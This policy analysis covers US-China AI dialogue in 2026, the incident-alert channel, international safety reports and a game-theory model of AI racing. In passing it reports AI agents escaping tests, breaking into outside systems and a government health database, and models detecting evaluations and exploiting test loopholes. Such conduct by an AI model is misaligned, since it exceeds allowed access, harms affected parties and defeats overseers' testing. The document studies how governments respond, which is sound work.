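MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was not a formal agreement, because each government would have kept humans in control whatever the other did. They think the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. If they are right, the statement is good evidence that the two governments shared a judgement about AI, but weak evidence that either would make concessions to reach an agreement.

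### Beijing, May 2026: a dialogue or a protocol

The US and China returned to the subject of AI in spring 2026, when officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes the change to shared alarm about Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking ability.

The two governments described the result differently. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally confirmed it. Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" for best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

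Trump was less sure that the two countries could agree on safeguards. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor, adding, "It does not really work that way too much."

### September 2026: AI joins the trade talks

Trade and finance officials took over the talks on AI that autumn. Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as describing a "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The earlier talks in Geneva had gone through a different channel and been led by different officials.

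This arrangement helped because Bessent and He were senior enough to make promises and already had to meet on other business. It also put AI safety and tariffs in the same talks, which made it easier to bargain one against the other. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators left chip export controls out of the AI talks.

Expectations had been low. The consultant Paul Triolo had predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. Bessent announced an American proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore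 alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how the system would work.

China had not publicly accepted the proposal by the next day. By 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an incident channel and an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the American version, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Their wording is very close, apart from the name of the technology. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese said it would take place in November.

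The governments could agree within a week because they left the difficult parts for later. A person involved on the Chinese side said these were postponed for lack of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天. The two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November.

### What each side wanted from the dialogue

After the summit, China presented the dialogue as one part of a larger effort to govern AI. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient global framework, Guo replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for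 China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Kratsios had warned against this kind of move towards global governance.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said their approaches would "not always converge".

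The Chinese state-media account suggested a different agenda, in which the two governments would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then write rules for reporting incidents and give more countries a voice. Both lists cover incidents, but Bessent's other items were exchanges of experience, while the Chinese account called for shared definitions and rules. China's official summary of the September agreement mentions neither list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

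### The incident channel in detail

The incident channel is the most specific measure the two governments have agreed on, but most details of its operation were still unknown in mid-November.

| Question | Public answer by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent spoke of threats to national security in September and of "serious" incidents in November. Neither government published a definition. |
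| Whose models does it cover? | Each government would report incidents involving its own country's models, according to Bessent. |
| How soon must a government send a warning? | Quickly, but with no deadline |
| Who staffs the channel? | Not stated |
| What must a warning contain? | Not stated |
| What should the other side do next? | Not stated |
| What happens if a government stays silent? | Not stated |

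Suppose an AI model escapes during testing at an American company and starts breaking into a Chinese port's computers. The port's operators can see that the attack is coming from the United States but cannot tell whether a person ordered it. A quick warning from the US government could stop them from treating an accident as an act of war.

For that to happen, the American government would have to know about the escape. Under current American law, the company might not have to report it, so the White House could learn of the break-in from Beijing. China's rules on generative AI leave a similar gap. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who considers the absence of private companies a weakness of the arrangement.

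American officials would then have to decide whether a break-in at a port was serious enough to report. If the test were national security, they might wait to see whether cargo stopped moving, whereas a test based on the model's behaviour would require them to give a warning at once. The July break-in at Hugging Face raises the same problem. It was clearly a serious incident involving American models, but it is debatable whether it threatened Chinese or American national security.

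The warning would also have to reach someone who understood it. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that finance officials negotiated the channel, and that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two militaries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. Neither government has said whether a warning about AI would go to a finance official, a diplomat, a military officer or an engineer.

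Finally, Beijing would have to decide whether the Americans were telling the truth or disguising a deliberate attack as an accident. The Americans could support their account by explaining how the model got in, but this would reveal the model's abilities and might expose weaknesses in other systems. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for sending and answering alerts, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

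### Hotlines that nobody answered

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries give reason for doubt. They announced a secure link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. It adds that China did not use the defence link during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

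The defence link might be too slow even for a willing government, because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. Its staff may also lack the expertise to explain what a model has done.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new channel depends only on both sides recognising that they are vulnerable, not on strategic trust. He suggested naming contacts, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. Officials who meet regularly would know whom to call and could agree on terms before an emergency.

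The Chinese state-media account called for stricter rules than Bessent had described: a list of reportable events, a time limit, a description of the information to share, and consequences for a government that failed to report. Such consequences would bring the channel close to the fifth step of agreement, verification and enforcement. But the account is not an official negotiating text, so it may reflect what Beijing wanted the public to hear more than what its negotiators proposed.

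### Did the November round take place?

The public record does not show that officials held a separate AI session in November, though they may have met privately. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for one. A week later, a photo caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as planned for that month.

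Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the meeting The Korea Times had taken to be the promised exchange. The meeting lasted about an hour. Trump's opening remarks were about Iran, trade and American farmers (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the conversation counted as the November round, its only reported result on AI was the principle about military decisions.

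This principle is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its wording may be weaker, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during an operation that a general has approved would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first.

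In that interview Bessent reported no agreement on what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or how to test models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Chips, copied models and accusations

The US limits the computing power available to Chinese developers, and China cannot easily separate these limits from talks about safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Washington sees the restrictions as a way to protect an American lead, but Beijing sees them as evidence that Americans may also want to hold China back when they talk about AI safety.

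A second dispute concerns distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In April 2026, weeks before Trump went to Beijing, the White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" and suggested that the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge "groundless". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that in July talks Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

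The dispute makes it harder to share anything about how models work. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, although access could help Chinese institutions find and fix flaws in their own systems. They consider the subject too sensitive in Washington to put on the agenda.

China has begun to develop its own export controls on AI. In October its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Like the American chip rules, the draft reflects both concern about AI's dangers and reluctance to share valuable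 technology.

Each government also sees the other as a source of the danger. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and China's minister of state security had warned in September about the hacking abilities of American models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told ThePrint that Chinese officials doubted whether the US regulated its most advanced models enough. That doubt could help the talks, since it gives China a reason to ask about American safeguards and the US a reason to explain them.

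These disputes have strained the talks but not ended them. The governments agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusations, and their leaders met in Shenzhen just after the new chip restrictions. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts worry the restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could test the improved relations.

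### Starting with narrow risks

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials with technical knowledge to meet often and compare methods for handling a short list of dangers, such as cyberattack, weapons and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. They think red lines and limits on releasing models might follow, but only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. A Tsinghua researcher quoted in *China, US launch AI dialogue* also thinks a sweeping framework is "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges and exercises in which both countries practise responding to an AI emergency.

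The record gives this approach some support. The principle of human control has spread from nuclear weapons to major military operations, and the 2024 talks, which produced only promises of more talks, led to an incident channel in 2026. But the Geneva dialogue lapsed, and it was revived more because of a powerful American model than because of anything officials had learned there. Technical exchanges will build trust only if the governments keep holding them when relations are bad or new leaders take office.

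### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and that Washington and Beijing will make the most important decisions separately. Sheehan thinks each government should reduce AI's dangers to protect its own country, whatever the other does, an approach the paper calls "AI safety in parallel".

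Talks could still help the two countries build safer systems, for instance by comparing tests for whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Such exchanges carry a risk, because knowing how to test for an ability can help a developer create it. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

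The other purpose is to show each government what its rival is doing. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese promise to test for a danger, but they could ask detailed questions and would soon learn whether the Chinese had thought about it seriously. The Chinese could do the same with the Americans. Without such contact, each side will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win the race.

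Parallel action explains the Lima statement well, since neither government wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. It works less well for measures that a country wants only if its rival adopts them too, such as delaying a powerful model. Trump expressed this difficulty in his remark about guardrails between competitors. Sheehan concedes that parallel action might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

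### Talks without limits

Others doubt that dialogue alone will change much. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would limit the models themselves, with "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China, however, has little reason to accept tighter limits than the US, which leads in AI, especially while Washington also restricts its access to chips. Harjani expects that "little will change" in the competition even if the incident channel works.

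Either government could also use the dialogue to gain an advantage. China might offer to do more work on safety in return for better chips. Sheehan thinks the US should refuse such a bargain because a half-hearted concession from China would not make models safe. The US might cite safety to press China to abandon open-source models, which Chinese companies rely on to spread their technology. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its industry.

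So far, the results fit Sheehan's account best, because neither government has given up a capability it wanted in exchange for restraint by the other. The incident channel is a partial exception because it requires both governments to take part, whereas a country can test its own models whatever its rival does. If the two governments publish a definition of an incident, name the people responsible and use the channel even when a warning is embarrassing, the case that narrow cooperation can grow will be stronger.

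## What pushes governments towards the same view

Two governments that identify the same danger may have learned about it from each other or noticed it independently. This affects how long their agreement is likely to last. Governments that react separately to a frightening new model may lose interest once the fear fades, whereas officials who have worked together for years at least share terms and contacts.

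### Five mechanisms of convergence

Holzinger and Knill sort the causes of policy convergence into five mechanisms, each of which should leave a different pattern.

| Mechanism | What happens | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent problem-solving | Governments face the same problem and react without consulting each other | Reactions soon after the problem appears, alike only in general terms |
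| Communication | Governments copy, learn from or work with each other | Gradual change, strongest among similar countries that meet often |
| International harmonisation | Governments obey a law they have agreed together | A jump when the law takes effect, among its members only |
| Regulatory competition | Governments adjust their rules so that their industries do not lose business | Often a drift towards laxer rules, among countries that trade heavily |
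| Imposition | A stronger country or institution makes a weaker one adopt a policy | Near-identical policies in the dependent countries |

Holzinger and Knill use a rainstorm to illustrate independent problem-solving, in which governments respond separately to the same problem. When it rains, many people open umbrellas, but others put on a hat or look for shelter. They behave alike only in the sense that they all react. Several governments have reacted to the same dangers from frontier AI in much the same way, with tests or reporting duties that differ in nearly every detail.

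Communication includes careful learning from another country's experience, joint work by experts, and plain copying. Copying is more likely when governments feel rushed or do not understand a new technology well, and both conditions apply to AI. Holzinger and Knill also expect a loosely defined policy to spread more easily, because adopting it requires little of a government. This may be why the language of "safe AI" has spread further than any particular safety test.

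Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tested three of the mechanisms on 40 environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The countries' policies became much more alike. Harmonisation was the main cause, communication contributed considerably, and competition seemed to play no part. Limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water show the effect of communication. They became stricter and more alike, although no international law required them and the theory of competition predicted that they would get laxer. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's limits.

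Governments have held summits on frontier AI for only three years, too short a time for a comparable test. The environmental results still suggest one reason why agreement on AI measures is so limited. The mechanism that had the most effect on environmental policy hardly exists for frontier AI outside the EU, whose 27 members share one law. Imposition is even rarer. The closest case is the reported American pressure to keep existential risk out of the Paris statement, which would have made governments more alike by getting them to omit the same risk.

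Similar policies do not show why governments adopted them, and timing alone is weak evidence. A causal claim is stronger if officials cite the supposed cause, if their response matches its specific content, or if governments it did not reach acted differently.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, so it cannot be the reason they named severe dangers there and could only have influenced their views later.

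For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda, but not the United States. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to publish. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government that nominated an expert therefore agreed to take part in a review of the science without accepting its conclusions.

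One of those conclusions, which bears directly on policy, was that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, however, so two governments could accept every finding and still choose different measures.

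The United States backed the first edition. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to sign the final version, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a piece in the newsletter Equitable Futures that strongly criticises the decision and relies partly on reporting by *TIME*. Bengio called the refusal largely symbolic. *TIME* could not establish whether the government objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international cooperation in general. The second explanation seems likelier, since the administration's own AI Action Plan had already named cyberattacks and weapons as dangers.

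Two cases suggest that shared science does not strongly affect governments' positions. India nominated an expert, and one of its ministers wrote a foreword, but the declaration from the summit it hosted that same month did not mention risk. The United States refused to back the report, though its Treasury secretary was warning about powerful models within months. Shared science was evidently not enough to keep risk in a joint declaration, and a government could recognise a danger without it. It may still have helped officials by giving them common definitions.

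### The UN panel's brief on loss of control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in unedited so that leaders would have it in New York for the General Debate. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system".

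Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to do so. All three conditions were met in July. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

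The brief reached officials. Guterres used it in New York, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the findings the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Two days later Bengio briefed the Security Council. But Trump ridiculed the gravest warnings the day after the brief came out, and his government had already voted against appointing the panel's members.

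Experts also disagreed about what the break-in showed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the model for what was mainly a failure of corporate oversight. They fear that governments will look for technical fixes and neglect corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply. They also question the panel's choice of this incident for its first brief and object to its lack of openness about how it works.

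The criticism is partly unfair, because the panel did draw the immediate lesson that the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity, though it considered the training of AI agents the more serious concern. The first diagnosis supports making companies pay for damage, while the second supports research on training and control. *Policy Diffusion*, a review of how policies spread, observes that promoters of a policy start work while people are still defining the problem. A shared event can therefore get governments discussing the same subject but leave them divided over what happened.

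### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought scientists, companies and officials together in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The listed affiliations include India's technology ministry, the EU AI Office, the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and CAICT, the Chinese institute that tests models, but no American government body.

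The contributors agreed that researchers should, among other things, develop tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They added a priority, preparing society for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

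The document describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It argues that sharing research priorities benefits everyone, with little or no competitive disadvantage. That makes agreement easier to reach, but also weaker evidence that governments would agree on harder questions, such as whether to delay a model. The document also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, governments' unwillingness to make companies use these methods is a bigger obstacle than gaps in the science.

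The three scientific documents have contributors in common. Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the committee that steered the Singapore Consensus. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the Safety Report and sat on the same committee. Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community, and Holzinger and Knill expect a shared view of a problem to spread through channels of this kind. But because of the overlap, an official who reads all three documents is not getting three fully independent assessments.

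### Unofficial dialogues between China and the West

Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang also convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, ministers meeting in Seoul warned of models that might copy and adapt themselves without permission. The Beijing proposal may have influenced the ministers, but scientists elsewhere had discussed the same danger, and China did not sign the ministers' text.

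A separate dialogue between Chinese and American security experts has a clearer link to official talks. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a security centre at Tsinghua University, describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 people attended, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". They also practised responding to two scenarios, one in which non-state actors threatened national security and one in which AI systems behaved inconsistently.

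Both subjects later came up between the governments. In May 2026 Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that autumn a Chinese state-media account proposed that the two countries first agree on how to grade AI risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. The overlap with the experts' subjects is specific enough to suggest that the experts helped prepare the agenda.

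Another plausible explanation is that the Chinese participants brought the idea of grading AI risks from home, since China's Framework 2.0 had proposed it two months before the Dubai meeting. Governments also influenced the experts, who based their discussion of nuclear weapons on what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima a year earlier.

### Models that hack and agents that escape

The hacking ability of the spring 2026 models and the break-in that July gave governments something concrete to react to. Some official statements and actions refer to them more directly than others.

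| Statement or action | Development | How direct is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's remarks, May 2026 | Hacking ability | He spoke of "a step change" in one model, probably Claude Mythos |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Hacking ability | It provides for reviews of models with strong hacking ability |
| Article by China's minister of state security, September 2026 | Hacking ability | He named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model |
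| Guterres's address to the UN, September 2026 | Break-in | He drew on the panel's brief about it |
| White House accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Probably the break-in | It covers unintended hacking by models but is not known to cite an incident |
| EU requests for information, disclosed in October 2026 | Break-in | Officials asked OpenAI about it |

The best-supported causal claim here is that the hacking ability of AI models raised official concern. Officials in both countries referred to particular models, and the American response matched the danger that had changed. The June order set up a review for hacking ability but none for help with pathogens, whereas general alarm would probably have produced something broader. Officials also had evidence beyond companies' own claims. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities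 found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

Both governments took the danger seriously, but Bessent worried about criminals and terrorists, while the Chinese minister worried about foreign powers. They were concerned about the same AI ability, though they still feared each other.

The break-in's influence is harder to isolate because it was one of several incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were involved in another incident in May, and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident gave Australia's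 government a direct stake in how an American company contains its agents.

The Security Council met that day, for the first time specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The break-in may not have prompted the meeting. The Center reports that France justified the meeting by arguing that AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, a concern about misuse by people that France could have raised even if no agent had ever escaped. The break-in's effect on the EU's requests is clearer, because officials asked about the incident itself. Even there, lawmakers had already given the AI Office its powers, and the break-in gave the office a reason to use them.

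### Appeals from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Eight weeks later Guterres gave a speech asking countries to create the conditions for "responsible pacing". Both requests were about making slower development possible, and neither set a date for it. The letter may have shaped his speech, although he and the employees could have taken the term "pacing" from the same wider debate.

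The chief executives' effect on governments is easier to trace because two politicians responded to them openly. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the companies' leaders were saying that preventing disaster could not "be left to them", as Borenstein and Peltz report. A year earlier, his colleague David Lammy had told the Council that the world was "about to be flooded with super-powerful AI" and that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations summary. Miliband went further and asked for global standards, citing the companies' warnings as a reason. But British ministers had named the same dangers since 2023, so the executives probably gave him a better argument for a view he already held.

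Amodei's essay had the opposite effect on Trump, pushing him away from recognising the danger. Trump's "hoax" posts came two days after the essay and were very closely linked to it. A warning can apparently be less persuasive to a politician who considers the person giving it an opponent.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman also asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments to share information about emerging threats. His speech cannot have prompted the US-China incident channel, because Bessent had announced the American proposal before the Council met.

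The speakers' nationality may limit their influence in Beijing. Zhang (2026) wrote in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that both companies were expected to brief the Council. But 尚 and 谭, who covered the meeting for Xinhua, name only Bengio and the heads of three American companies as invited speakers. Beijing at first dismissed Claude Mythos as American hype, and it might find a Chinese company's warning easier to believe.

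Suspicion of the companies extends beyond China. According to Stanciuc, Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people think the warnings are a marketing stunt, but answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Their confirmation is a good reason to believe the incidents happened, but it does not settle whether the rules the companies propose would also benefit their own business.

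### Public opinion

Worried voters could push elected governments in the same direction, but differences in public concern between countries do not match differences in policy. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, not including China, in the first half of 2025. A median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 percent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent. Yet South Korea, unlike the United States, has a binding national law on frontier AI.

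The question was about daily life, so a worried respondent may have been thinking of jobs or children's schoolwork. The survey came before the models and incidents of 2026. Public opinion may matter more for changes within a country than for differences between countries. Trump offered to work with Democrats on safeguards just after midterm elections in which data centres had been unpopular. He may have been responding to voters, but he did not give that as his reason.

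### Rivalry, industry and national stories

Several forces keep governments' positions apart even when they face the same evidence, most obviously rivalry. Washington agreed to the incident channel with Beijing, which did not affect its lead in AI, but rejected institutions that might one day limit that lead.

Bengio told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose. He is right that nobody forces a company to release a model, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its competitors. Governments may likewise fear falling behind a rival state if they slow down alone.

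Industry can weaken rules more directly. India, for example, quickly withdrew its permission rule after start-ups and investors protested. But industry does not always increase disagreement between governments. A company that sells in many countries has reason to want one set of standards, as Altman did at the UN.

Holzinger and Knill offer a reason why this pressure may affect some AI rules more than others. Many scholars expect competition to weaken rules on how companies make a product, because production can move to a laxer country. Rules on the product itself can hold up better, since a large market can refuse goods that do not comply. A limit on training is a production rule, while a test for every model on sale is a product rule. Governments have indeed adopted tests more readily than limits on training. But competition had no visible effect on environmental policy, and governments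 also compete over AI for military reasons, which the theory does not cover.

*Policy Diffusion* notes that policymakers sometimes base their reactions to other governments' decisions on false assumptions. Trump did so when he justified caution about American rules by saying that China had no such restrictions.

Deeper differences may come from the stories nations tell about themselves. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the EU in pairs. They argue that economic interests and technical disagreements only partly explain why policies diverge. Each government also draws on a collective story about its people and what the state should do with technology, which shapes the benefits and harms it notices. They would like policymakers to understand each other's stories, but think it more practical to look for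 narrow technical problems that all sides need to solve.

National stories change slowly, so they don't explain well why Trump changed his tone several times in one autumn. They fit lasting differences better, such as China's insistence on an equal right to develop AI and the EU's reliance on law. But interests could also explain these differences, since China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and the EU has few frontier developers to protect. A country whose national story and interests favour opposite policies would be a better test.

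### Where only the timing fits

Some apparent effects of the 2026 incidents are linked to them by little more than timing. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The 2022 debate took place in September, two months before ChatGPT came out, so most of the rise could have happened before any agent escaped. The count also includes speeches about access to AI, not just its dangers.

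Zhang reports that the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their safety framework on 14 September 2026, with an updated classification of risks. China had published the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so a third was due. The release date is therefore weak evidence that the framework was a response to the break-in two months before. New provisions on escaping agents would be better evidence.

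The EU AI Act provides firmer evidence of influence. Its explanatory text repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control word for word, which can hardly be a coincidence. The 22-country declaration on human control also looks like a result of communication, since its signatories were mostly European and already had much in common. But governments that already agree are also the most likely to sign together, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Holzinger and colleagues considered the same problem for environmental treaties. They argued that countries with the same preferences may still not adopt the same policy, because each is tempted to let the others bear the cost, and that a binding treaty can overcome this. The 22-country declaration is not binding, so it does not remove that temptation.

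## Why agreeing on the danger may not change behaviour: models and experiments

Two governments can agree on AI's dangers and still race each other to build it, because each may want the other to be the one that holds back. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show when this motive would lead governments to race.

### Two states with identical beliefs

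Imagine two states that must each decide whether to race to develop very powerful AI or hold back. They agree completely about the stakes, measured in arbitrary units:

- Winning the race is worth V = 10.
- Falling behind costs L = 5.
- If both states hold back, each gains B = 5.
- A catastrophe costs each state D = 100, whoever causes it.
- The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do.

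A state that races alone can expect V − p₁D, while the state that holds back gets −L − p₁D. If both race, each gets half the prize on average, for an expected payoff of V/2 − p₂D. The table shows one state's payoffs for three pairs of probabilities.

| What happens | p₁ = 4%, p₂ = 8% | p₁ = 6%, p₂ = 12% | p₁ = 6%, p₂ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 6 | 4 | 4 |
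| The rival races alone | −9 | −11 | −11 |
| Both race | −3 | −7 | −15 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both hold back |

At 4 and 8 percent, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. It brings 6 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and −3 instead of −9 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −3, although each would get 5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Because the two states already agree on the danger, better science about AI risk would help them only if it raised their estimates.

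At 6 and 12 percent, each state's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Each state now needs assurance, and will hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. At exactly 80 percent, it can expect 1.8 from holding back (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 11) and also 1.8 from racing (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 7).

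At 6 and 20 percent, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The states need no treaty, since each would show restraint anyway.

Two comparisons produce these results. A state whose rival holds back will race if p₁D is less than V − B, which here means a risk below 5 percent. A state whose rival races will race too if (p₂ − p₁)D is less than V/2 + L, which here means that joining adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. The second comparison depends on the added risk, not the total. If one racer brought a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and two brought 55 percent, a state facing a racing rival would still do better by racing (a payoff of −50) than by holding back (−55).

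*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar but stronger result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. If the winner takes nearly everything and everyone shares the risk, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a state waits. Greater danger also widens the range of conditions in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. In the simpler game, mutual restraint would also be stable at 50 and 55 percent, so a shared fear could still help states that trusted each other.

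### A larger prize undoes the effect of recognised risk

Suppose the two states that estimated the risks at 6 and 20 percent come to believe that AI will transform economies and military power more than they had thought, so V rises from 10 to 20. Racing alone is now worth 14, against 5 for mutual restraint. If both race, each gets −10, slightly better than the −11 for holding back alone. Racing is now the better choice whatever the other state does, though neither state has changed its view of the danger.

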